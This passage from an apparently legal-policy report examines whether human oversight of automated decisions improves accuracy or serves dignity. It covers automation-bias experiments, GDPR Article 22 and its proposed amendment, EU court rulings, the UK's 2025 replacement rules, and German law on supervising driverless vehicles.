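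The problem persists with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they held more favourable views of AI. An employer can change how much effort a correction takes. A form that takes one click to approve but requires a written justification to override lowers *d*, although it may also lower *f* by discouraging careless overrides.

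*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and compared them with the research available at the time. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. The paper concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggested people could not reliably do what any of these policies required. People discounted accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate, while judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode risk-score recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

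The judges are harder to assess than the police, because nobody can check whether a detained defendant would have offended if released. Some of the overrides may have been right, but a judge who overrides mostly towards detention is not correcting errors equally in both directions.

The obvious remedies did poorly in Green's survey. Explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust it more when it was wrong. Automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Green traces part of the difficulty to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An agency buys a system because it outperforms its staff, then asks the same staff to judge when the system is wrong, which is harder than doing the original task. Green also reports one encouraging case, in which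 child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a tool that scored families for risk. So the evidence doesn't show that *d* is always low. Green proposes requiring agencies to provide evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

A meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies found that humans and AI working together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024, summarised in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). Combining them reduced performance in decision tasks but improved it in creative ones. It also reduced performance when the AI was better than the human, and improved it when it wasn't.

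The relevant question for a safety law is whether the system does better with an overseer than without one, so comparing the pair with the better of the human or the AI alone is not always the right test. A pair can outperform the AI and still do worse than a skilled human alone. But where the AI is the stronger partner, a pair that fails this test has done worse than the AI alone, which means the human lowered its performance. The formula predicts this pattern. The experiments used older models, and as systems improve, human involvement will worsen results on more tasks. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for advertising a human in the loop, as polluters advertise green credentials, without any evidence of what the human contributes.

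Some arrangements do raise *d*. Green mentions experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system, since their early experience with it strongly shapes how they behave later. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on the interface and neglected the design of the overseer's work. A reviewer with a quota of 200 files a day will approve most of them whatever the interface. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise asks that overriding the system not harm the career of someone who works to a throughput target.

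The same book recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong. An employer could also keep mixing such cases into the ordinary workload. The share that overseers catch estimates *d*, and the share of known-correct cases that they overturn estimates *f*. Overseers may dislike this, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, but without some such check the employer doesn't know whether its safeguard works.

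### Bias that no single file shows

Crootof and colleagues treat correcting bias as a separate role from correcting errors, and an overseer can reduce errors without removing bias. Suppose that a bank's system wrongly refuses 30% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 15% in another. An overseer who catches 40% of the wrong refusals in both groups reduces these figures to 18% and 9%. Fewer applicants are wrongly refused, but those in the first group are still twice as likely to be. To remove the difference, she would have to catch 70% in the first group while still catching 40% in the second. She cannot tell from any single file that this is needed, because the bias is visible only in the totals.

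A human overseer can also make an AI system less safe. Green's survey reports that judges given risk scores often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened racial gaps in pretrial detention. Those judges had full discretion, which fourteen of the policies Green surveyed present as a protection.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system, in an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. To simulate work, each person added up as many sums as possible in five minutes. Then, to simulate repaying a loan, each received money that tripled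 in value and decided how much of it to return. The researchers trained models to predict the results. A "generic" model, which used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned more if the person they chose performed well. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told those who saw grades which model they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

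The warning made no detectable difference. Participants followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model, this preference disappeared, but bias by nationality did not decrease. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet the professionals often did not follow the models' recommendations. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants tended to override the fair model in favour of the kind of candidate they already preferred, and to follow the generic model when its recommendation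 matched their preference.

The study compares professionals who had AI with professionals who had none. It doesn't compare the professionals who had AI with the generic model choosing alone, which is the comparison that matters for a safety law. The model strongly favoured men and the participants often ignored it, so they probably reduced its bias but also lost much of its accuracy. The experiment supports the claim that professionals who knew a model discriminated were still influenced by its bias, but not the broader claim that oversight is useless against bias.

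An overseer whose pay depends on results also has a reason to go along with discrimination, because the generic model was more accurate than the fair one, at about 92% against 85% in the lending task. In follow-up interviews with thirteen participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for guidance on when to override and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

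The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and calls for continuous monitoring of the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. The person doing this monitoring would study aggregate results and would not need to review individual cases.

### The power to stop

A person with a stop button has to notice that the system as a whole has gone wrong and stop it before it does much harm, but she does not have to judge each output. Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure in a given year, *s* the chance that she stops it in time, and *L* the harm that stopping it would avert. Let *q* be the chance that she shuts down a system that is working properly, and *C* the resulting loss. The stop button is worth having if *p·s·L* is greater than *q·C*.

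That condition does not include the system's ordinary error rate. A developer can cut ordinary errors from 10% to 2% without making a rare breakdown any less likely, and *L* may grow as people hand more decisions to a system they have come to trust. The case for a power to stop the system can therefore remain just as strong even as fewer ordinary errors weaken the case for overriding single decisions.

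MIDAS shows how much harm a faulty system can do when people are slow to stop it. It ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. If it produced its 40,195 unreviewed findings at a steady pace and 85% were wrong, each week of delay added about 350 false findings of fraud. A reviewer who rechecked a hundred of the first month's cases would probably have seen that something was badly wrong, even without being especially good at judging claims. The people affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

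In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian after giving its operator almost no time to act. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the crash as an example of "trivial monitoring", where a person can halt a process but not otherwise shape it. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing anything from the operator. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software had no category for someone crossing outside a crosswalk and spent about four seconds misclassifying her. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

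An attentive operator might have seen the pedestrian without a warning. But Uber was relying on someone to sit with her hands near the wheel, never touching it, and stay ready for an event that almost never happened. Chiodo and colleagues expect people whose only role is to stop a system to be especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to intervene. The courts nevertheless held the operator liable and not the company.

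Overseers can also fail when they have enough time to act. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, its alarm, which used no AI, detected the fire but didn't give the exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day and working unsupervised. He sent a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic, and then he called his manager instead of the fire brigade. More than half an hour passed between the first alarm and the call for help. Chiodo and colleagues sort such breakdowns into failures of the AI, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside circumstances, and several of these occurred together at Notre-Dame. A law that requires a stop button addresses only a small part of these failures.

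As AI systems improve, their overseers intervene less often and get less practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, states that "Oversight degrades the overseer." The loss of skill is worst for rare events, which are also the ones where stopping the system matters most. In the terms above, *s* falls as failures become rarer. The paper calls for designs that keep overseers engaged in the moment and maintain their skills over time, and for monitoring how well they perform. Airlines do something similar when they make pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. An organisation that doesn't fund such measures may find that its overseers can't use their power to stop the system.

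### Lobel's case for keeping people out

If people often make mistakes when they override good systems, safety might sometimes require the law to stop them from intervening. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that lawmakers judge AI's failures in absolute terms instead of comparing them with people's failures at the same task. Lawmakers have written many laws that restrict automation and virtually none that require it. Where a machine has proven safer or more consistent, Lobel wants the law to encourage its use, sometimes mandate it, and in some circumstances prohibit human intervention.

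Lobel's main example is driving. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel approves of the vetoes, arguing that a trucker who can override the system may make the road less safe. She also cites aviation, where aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. She thinks that if passengers accept this, they can learn to accept self-driving cars that are "a lot safer" than human drivers.

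For single decisions, the formula supports Lobel. Once *e·d* drops below (1 − *e*)*·f*, every additional reviewer of the same quality adds errors, and a law that requires one makes people less safe. The evidence on dermatologists and judges suggests that this can happen with trained professionals. Lobel and Green agree on much of the evidence about bad overrides but disagree about what to do with the algorithm. Green says that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm to run without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Lobel is thinking of systems that have already outperformed people and wants to let them run, so both could be right about different systems.

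Her evidence that a given system has outperformed people is sometimes thin. For example, she cites a US government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. The figure doesn't show how often a machine would fail in place of human drivers, or what new kinds of crash it would cause. Green adds that blaming crashes on human error obscures the role of carmakers and traffic engineers.

Crootof and colleagues wrote before Lobel, but their work supports an objection to her proposal. They warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness, as if the strengths of the two would add up. Crootof and colleagues advise regulating the combined system instead. Lobel doesn't add a human by reflex, but the six comparisons she asks lawmakers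 to make are all between the machine and the human, and none measures how the two perform together. A machine that outperforms a doctor may still do better working with the doctor than alone, and the only way to find out is to test them together.

The aviation example also gives Lobel's argument only limited support. The rule makes pilots use the autopilot to hold altitude, which it does more precisely than they can, but they stay in the cockpit and can take over if it fails. A truck law could likewise limit people's role in routine driving and keep them available for emergencies. It could stop a passenger from grabbing the wheel of a truck that steers better than he does, and still require a control room that can halt the whole fleet when a faulty software update sends trucks through red lights.

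## What does a legal right to a human decision require?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes three exceptions, for contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for explicit consent, and none of them depends on the system's accuracy. For example, Article 22 would restrict a bank that decides by software alone and gets 3% of its decisions wrong, but not a rival that has an officer consider every file and gets 5% wrong.

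Under the test set out at the start, a duty rests on dignity if it would still apply after the machine was proven better than a human. But Article 22 has many parts, and recital 71, which explains it, is partly about errors, so the right-hand column below gives the rationale that best explains each part.

| Element | What the GDPR provides | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the right | The individual whom the decision concerns | Dignitary |
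| "Solely" automated | No meaningful human part in the decision | Dignitary |
| Significant effects | Legal effects, or effects of similar weight | Either |
| Contract exception | Automation necessary for a contract | Neither |
| Legal exception | Automation that a law authorises, with safeguards | Neither |
| Consent exception | Automation that the person explicitly accepts | Dignitary |
| Human intervention | A person at the organisation looks again, on request | Either |
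| Stating one's view | The affected person can put her side | Mostly dignitary |
| Contesting | She can challenge the result | Either |
| Sensitive data | Tighter limits on using data such as health or ethnicity | Partly safety |
| Recital 71 on method | Sound statistics, fewer errors, no discrimination | Safety |

### The person and the trigger

Only an individual can hold the right under Article 22, and only for decisions about themselves. A company can't use it when an algorithm cuts off its credit line, and neither can the children of a woman whose mortgage application an algorithm refused, although they lose the house too. A safety rule, by contrast, would normally protect anyone whom an error hurts, as the operator of a power grid protects every household on it.

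Lawyers disagreed for years about whether a "right not to be subject" to an automated decision is a right to object, which a person has to claim, or a ban on making such decisions. The EU Court of Justice read it as a ban in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody complains. A right to object would do little for the many people who never learn that software decided their case.

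The right to a human decision now covers more kinds of decisions than it used to. Article 15 of the 1995 Directive covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Article 22 of the GDPR omits that limit, though recital 71 still mentions it. Guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU law until 2018, give speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making without profiling. The old worry about the "data shadow" doesn't fit such a fine well, since a camera that measures speed doesn't build a picture of the driver. Pasquale's objection to the red-light camera, that no responsible person answers for the fine, fits better.

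Either rationale can explain why the effects must be significant, because human time costs money and lawmakers have to ration it. The Working Party's examples include the loss of housing benefit, refusal of entry to a country, and decisions that affect someone's access to credit, work, health care or education. It is harder to explain why the effects need not be bad. A loan approved by software also has legal effects, since it binds the borrower to a contract. The EU's directive on police data, adopted alongside the GDPR, refers to "adverse" legal effects, and the 1995 Directive let companies automate a contract decision without further safeguards if they gave the applicant what she had asked for. The GDPR has neither limit. A successful applicant has no error to correct and nothing to contest, so only the strong form of the dignitary rationale, according to which machine judgment is itself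 the wrong, would explain why the law covers her. The drafters may not have considered successful applicants, who would probably never sue.

### Three ways to automate lawfully

An organisation may automate a decision that is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract with the affected person. The Working Party read "necessary" strictly, so automation doesn't qualify if a less intrusive method would also work. But it accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. This exception serves business, and neither the dignitary nor the safety rationale explains it. The employer doesn't have to show that the software sifts well, and the number of rejected candidates doesn't reduce each one's need for a hearing.

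A national or EU law can also authorise automated decisions, for example to monitor fraud and tax evasion, which Recital 71 mentions. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require human intervention to be one of them. The recital lists it as a safeguard that should apply "in any case", but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding. A legislature can limit which decisions may be automated. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no margin of judgment. This fits the argument from individual justice quite closely, because if a rule leaves an official nothing to weigh, the citizen can still dispute the facts but cannot ask her to judge the case differently.

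The consent exception is the best evidence of the rationale. Safety rules seldom let people opt out, partly because others share the risk. An airline passenger, for example, can't agree to fly without a pilot. But the loan applicant can agree to let a machine decide about her, because the right to a human decision is hers to waive. This fits the view that dignity is owed to the individual better than the view that treating someone as an object is wrong even if she agrees to it. However, her consent means little if the bank offers no other way to apply, and the GDPR counts consent only if it is freely given.

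Even after she consents to an automated decision, she keeps the right to ask for human intervention. The contract and consent exceptions both require at least three safeguards: human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a right to contest the decision. Where no exception applies, Article 22 requires constitutive involvement, meaning that the bank may not make the decision without a human. Under these two exceptions, it requires only corrective involvement, which happens when the affected person asks for it.

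The difference in labour is large. Suppose a bank receives 20,000 loan applications a month and an officer needs fifteen minutes for each. The work takes 5,000 hours, which requires about 33 full-time officers. If the bank automates the decisions, refuses 6,000 people, and one in twenty of them asks for a half-hour review, the reviews take 150 hours, or about a month's work for one officer. The other 5,700 refused applicants get no human attention. Some will have nothing to say, but others may not know that they can ask for a review, or may find it hard to write the request.

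### A hearing for the person, statistics for the errors

The safeguards include a right to state one's view, separate from the right to contest the decision. Contesting a decision requires a claim that it is wrong. The woman whose ex-husband ran up debts in her name could make that claim, but she could also explain her situation and ask the bank to take it into account. A rule concerned only with errors would hardly need the separate right, though people's explanations also reveal wrong data. The Working Party says the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies.

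Recital 71 calls on organisations to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the factors that make data inaccurate, keep the risk of errors low, and prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion or health. A team could do all of this by testing and retuning the model, without opening an individual file, so by the report's other test it is a safety duty. The recital relies on statistical and technical measures for this work rather than on the human reviewer, who appears in a separate list next to the right to state one's view. That division looks sensible, whether or not the drafters had the evidence in mind, because people are poor at catching errors and bias one file at a time.

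Article 22's limit on sensitive data is also relevant to discrimination. Even where an exception allows a solely automated decision, an organisation may not base it on data such as health, religion or ethnic origin unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The limit also protects privacy. It does less to prevent bias than it seems to, because a model can often infer a forbidden trait from permitted data.

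Both concerns were present when the EU drafted the 1995 Directive, though accuracy was secondary. In 1990 the European Commission warned of decisions based on a "data shadow" and said its proposal would protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. This is the weak form of the dignitary rationale. When the Commission revised the proposal in 1992, it added a worry about what is now called automation bias: a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The Commission objected that the decision-maker would be abdicating her responsibility, but didn't claim that she would make more mistakes. It concluded that software could assist a decision but that human judgment must have its place. Its example was an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely on the results of a computerised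 psychological test, and the example doesn't depend on whether the test is any good.

### The score that decides

Companies that want to avoid Article 22 can split the work, so that one firm's software produces a score and another firm's employee acts on it. The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the result. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

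The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank counted as a decision-maker, the applicant could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the bank didn't know how the score was produced.

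Both rationales fit the judgment. The Court described Article 22 as protection against the particular risks of automated processing and cited recital 71 on discrimination, which sounds like the safety rationale. But its test also applies when a loan officer defers to the score on her screen, and a defender of the dignitary rationale would say that such an officer hasn't judged anyone. The Court didn't need to choose between the rationales, because under either one, a person who only passes on a score does not provide what the law is meant to secure.

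The ruling complicates the hearing that Article 22 is supposed to secure. If SCHUFA makes the decision, SCHUFA has to provide the human, and its employee can correct a wrong entry but can't grant a loan. The bank's officer, who can grant one, may not know why the score is low. The agency couldn't help the woman with her ex-husband's debts, because her score reflects them correctly. She needs the bank's officer, who could overlook them. But the more the law focuses on the agency, the more the officer may become like the clerk at the motor vehicle office, who listens to people but has no authority to help them.

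"Draws strongly" is also difficult to measure, because an officer who nearly always agrees with a reliable score may be deferring to it or may have checked it. Suppose the officers at one bank study every low-scoring application and, for good reasons, refuse 97% of them, while the officers at another refuse 97% without reading the files. The two banks' records look the same, so only evidence about how the officers work can distinguish them.

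### An explanation the applicant can use

A person can't say much against an automated refusal if she doesn't know the reasons for it. The text of Article 22 of the GDPR contains no right to an explanation, but Recital 71 mentions one, and Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Scholars argued for years about whether these provisions together gave people a right to an explanation of their own case.

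*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice on 27 February 2025, concerned a customer, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that CK wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not make sense of either. The Court suggested that the agency might instead tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

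The court linked this duty to the safeguards in Article 22, reasoning that people need the explanation to state their view and contest the decision effectively. That is a dignitary purpose, close to the argument about giving someone a chance to answer. The explanation also helps accuracy by letting people find mistakes in their data, but an audit could find those mistakes without any explanation to the customer.

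The Court's suggestion helps some people more than others. Suppose the bank tells the woman with her ex-husband's debts that it would have approved her if she had owed €4,000 less. She then knows which amount to contest, and can say that the €4,000 was his. But a statement of this kind mainly tells people what would have changed the model's output. It doesn't explain why the bank counts a debt she never chose to take on, and she needs that reason to dispute the rule itself.

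An agency can no longer refuse access automatically by invoking a trade secret. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, and the Court found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR.

### How much human is enough

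If a human takes a real part in a decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the person affected loses both the protection of the ban and the right to demand a review. This gives organisations a strong reason to involve a human, but the Working Party said that they can't avoid the rule by "fabricating" human involvement. The oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person responsible for it must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

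Courts have found it difficult to decide what counts as human involvement. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged them for fraud, and it said that a team of employees had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human involvement in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Both courts considered the same arrangement, but the appeal court required more proof of what Uber's staff had done.

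Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to a public body. The country's employment service had developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, which affected the support they could get. A lower court had cleared the system because counsellors made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that a counsellor's formal power to decide was not enough alone, and that the lower court had to examine how far the computed chances influenced her decision.

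These tests cover the human's authority, her competence and how closely she considered the case, but not whether she lowers the error rate. An officer who reads everything, thinks hard and overturns more correct results than wrong ones would satisfy the Working Party, though she makes the bank's decisions worse. A safety regulator would want to know her record, but it matters much less if the law is there to ensure that somebody has considered the applicant. An officer with no time to read the files would serve neither purpose.

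### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity that it presented as a way to cut compliance costs. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* (2025) summarised the proposal the same day.

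Its change to Article 22 had two parts. The first would have reworded the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. The conditions would have been the same three exceptions, so this was partly a matter of emphasis. The second concerned the word "necessary" in the contract exception. Under Recital 38 of the proposal, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a company could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. On a strict reading of the present law, the bank with 20,000 applications can't call automation necessary, because it could hire 33 officers. Under the proposal, being able to hire them wouldn't rule out automation.

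The same recital would have required companies to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. The necessity test would thus have compared automated solutions only with one another, no longer with a human decision.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, at first seemed to reject the proposed changes to Article 22. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council draft that had removed the changes to the article's structure. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also reported that the proposal to weaken the article was gone.

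In April, Cyprus, which then held the Council's rotating presidency and so drafted the compromises, partly restored the proposed change. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that it had "reinstated" an amendment to Article 22. The new version kept the prohibition, the wording about a right, and the three exceptions as they stand in the GDPR. But recital 38 also returned, with the clarification that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), repeats that clarification. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* highlighted the more protective half of the redrafted recital, which restates the right not to be subject to automated processing. In June the presidency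 left both the recital and the amendment unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

The Council drafts up to June restored the form of the right but kept much of the substance of the Commission's change, moving it from the article to a recital. The move weakens the change, because a court may not use a recital to override the article itself. But "necessary" is vague, and courts often use recitals to interpret vague words, so a bank's lawyers would certainly cite this one.

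The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). By then Ireland had taken over the presidency and redrafted the package. Its texts of 3 September and 2 October brought back a provision on AI training that Cyprus had moved to a recital (European Law Blog, *A Tempting Shortcut*), and the wording on Article 22 could have changed too. Two summaries of the October position, *Digital Rulebook* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin and one by SCL, a publication for technology lawyers, cover the main GDPR changes without mentioning Article 22. This might mean that the Council left the June wording alone, but short summaries leave out a lot. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* links to the text itself, Council document ST 14756/2026.

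The European Parliament had not adopted a position by 10 November 2026, when Lewis Silkin published its summary, and talks with the Council can't start until Parliament has one. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members have pushed to keep the present ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. noyb's assessment covers the whole package, so it is a poor guide to how Parliament will vote on Article 22. EU leaders want to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027. The 2016 text applies until Parliament and the Council agree.

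These drafts weaken the claim that a human must decide but keep the hearing afterwards. If the contract exception covers any decision that a contract requires, a machine could make the first decision in most lending, insurance and hiring, and the person affected would have to ask for a human. The strong form of the dignitary rationale would then lose most of its legal force in those areas, though the weak form would keep its force for people who ask.

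The change didn't serve the safety rationale either. The Commission's recital gives legal certainty as the reason for it, and the company would not have to prove anything about its error rate. A lawmaker who thought that machines now decide better than people could have allowed automation on condition that the company prove it. In its June note, the Council of the EU records that the package had no impact assessment and that a significant number of governments had raised this as a concern. So nobody had formally estimated how many wrong refusals the change would cause or prevent.

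### Britain's replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposed. In 2021 a government taskforce on regulation recommended deleting Article 22. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D.

The British rule generally allows organisations to make significant decisions about people by automated means. An organisation may rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, and needs neither a contract nor consent. If the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, the old approach still applies and the organisation needs a special justification for automating it.

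| Version | Starting rule | Does it matter that a human could decide? | Human intervention afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force | Ban with three exceptions | Yes, under the contract exception | On request, if the decision rests on contract or consent |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permission on three conditions | No | As in the GDPR |
| Council drafts, April to June 2026 | Ban with three exceptions | No, according to a recital | As in the GDPR |
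| UK Act of 2025 | Permission, except for sensitive data | No | On request |

In exchange, organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply even when a law authorises the decision, whereas Article 22 of the EU's GDPR leaves the choice of safeguards in such cases to the authorising law. A British benefits claimant may therefore have a clearer right to reach a person than a claimant in some EU countries, although the British rule does much less to prevent automated decisions.

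The Act thus abandons the idea that machine judgment is wrong in itself but keeps the right to be heard, which the philosophical arguments supported most strongly. The ban now protects only people whose sensitive data the machine would use. Concerns about discrimination and privacy can explain that limit, but if being judged by a machine were itself an insult, the insult would be just as great when the machine used only a salary and a postcode.

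Britain's statute also addresses how much human involvement is enough. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. That resembles the inquiry in *SCHUFA* into how strongly a lender draws on a score. But Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. If a minister decided that a brief check of a screen was enough, people in those cases would lose their rights under the Act to explain their side, have a human reconsider the decision, and challenge the result, because these safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions.

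## What does safety law require of the human in charge?

Since 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads in approved areas. Somebody must be able to switch the vehicle off at any moment, and the law specifies what qualifications and equipment that person needs and who supervises them. The law protects people through duties on those who build and run the vehicle, and gives passengers and pedestrians no right to a human driver.

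Putting a person in charge would not be enough. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down a passenger jet carrying 290 civilians. The ship's automated radar system had at first identified the jet as an enemy, and nobody on board was willing to challenge it. Jones (2015) opens *The Ironies of Automation Law* with this case and argues that lawmakers tend to respond to automation by inserting or removing a human, which often leaves the value they wanted to protect more exposed than before.

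### The person who can stop the car

The German government explained in its 2021 bill, published by the parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), that EU approval rules had always presupposed a driver, whereas autonomous driving does without one. The bill created a new role, "technical supervision". *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), gives the role's legal definition: a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve driving manoeuvres.

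The Road Traffic Act, reproduced on Verkehrslexikon, requires a vehicle that can do all the driving in its approved area without permanent monitoring, so the supervisor doesn't steer or have to keep watch. She steps in when the vehicle gets stuck. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line. The vehicle may not break traffic rules on its own, so it stops in the safest place it can find, switches on its hazard lights, proposes a manoeuvre and sends her data about the scene. If she can judge the situation from the data, and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic, she approves it and the vehicle carries it out.

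The vehicle needs her approval to pass the van, so she is a gate for that manoeuvre. For ordinary driving, she and the passengers are switches, because any of them can deactivate the vehicle.

The Act relies heavily on the vehicle to detect its own problems, requiring it to detect the limits of its abilities, report faults and warn the supervisor with time to spare. She must deactivate the vehicle immediately when it signals that she should, but she has no duty to look out for failures that it misses. The Uber test car described earlier failed in this way. For vehicles still in testing, the Act requires a supervisor on the spot to monitor them constantly. It thus requires less human attention once a vehicle has been shown to drive safely, which makes sense if the purpose of that attention is safety.

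The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the implementing regulation, sets high entry requirements for supervisors. A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the vehicle's manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. She can have no more than three penalty points. She may use assistants who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The assistants must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test on simulated breakdowns, which should help to preserve seldom-used skills. The regulation doesn't expressly require the supervisor herself to repeat her training.

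The vehicle's keeper, usually the organisation that runs it, must appoint the supervisor and provide suitable rooms and computer systems. The provisions on keepers and supervisors don't limit how many vehicles one person may look after. If each of 60 vehicles needs three minutes of help every two hours, that makes 90 minutes of work per hour, which is too much for one person, and even two would sometimes leave a vehicle waiting. An authority can ask about staffing before it approves a route, but it may not know how often the vehicles will need help until they are running.

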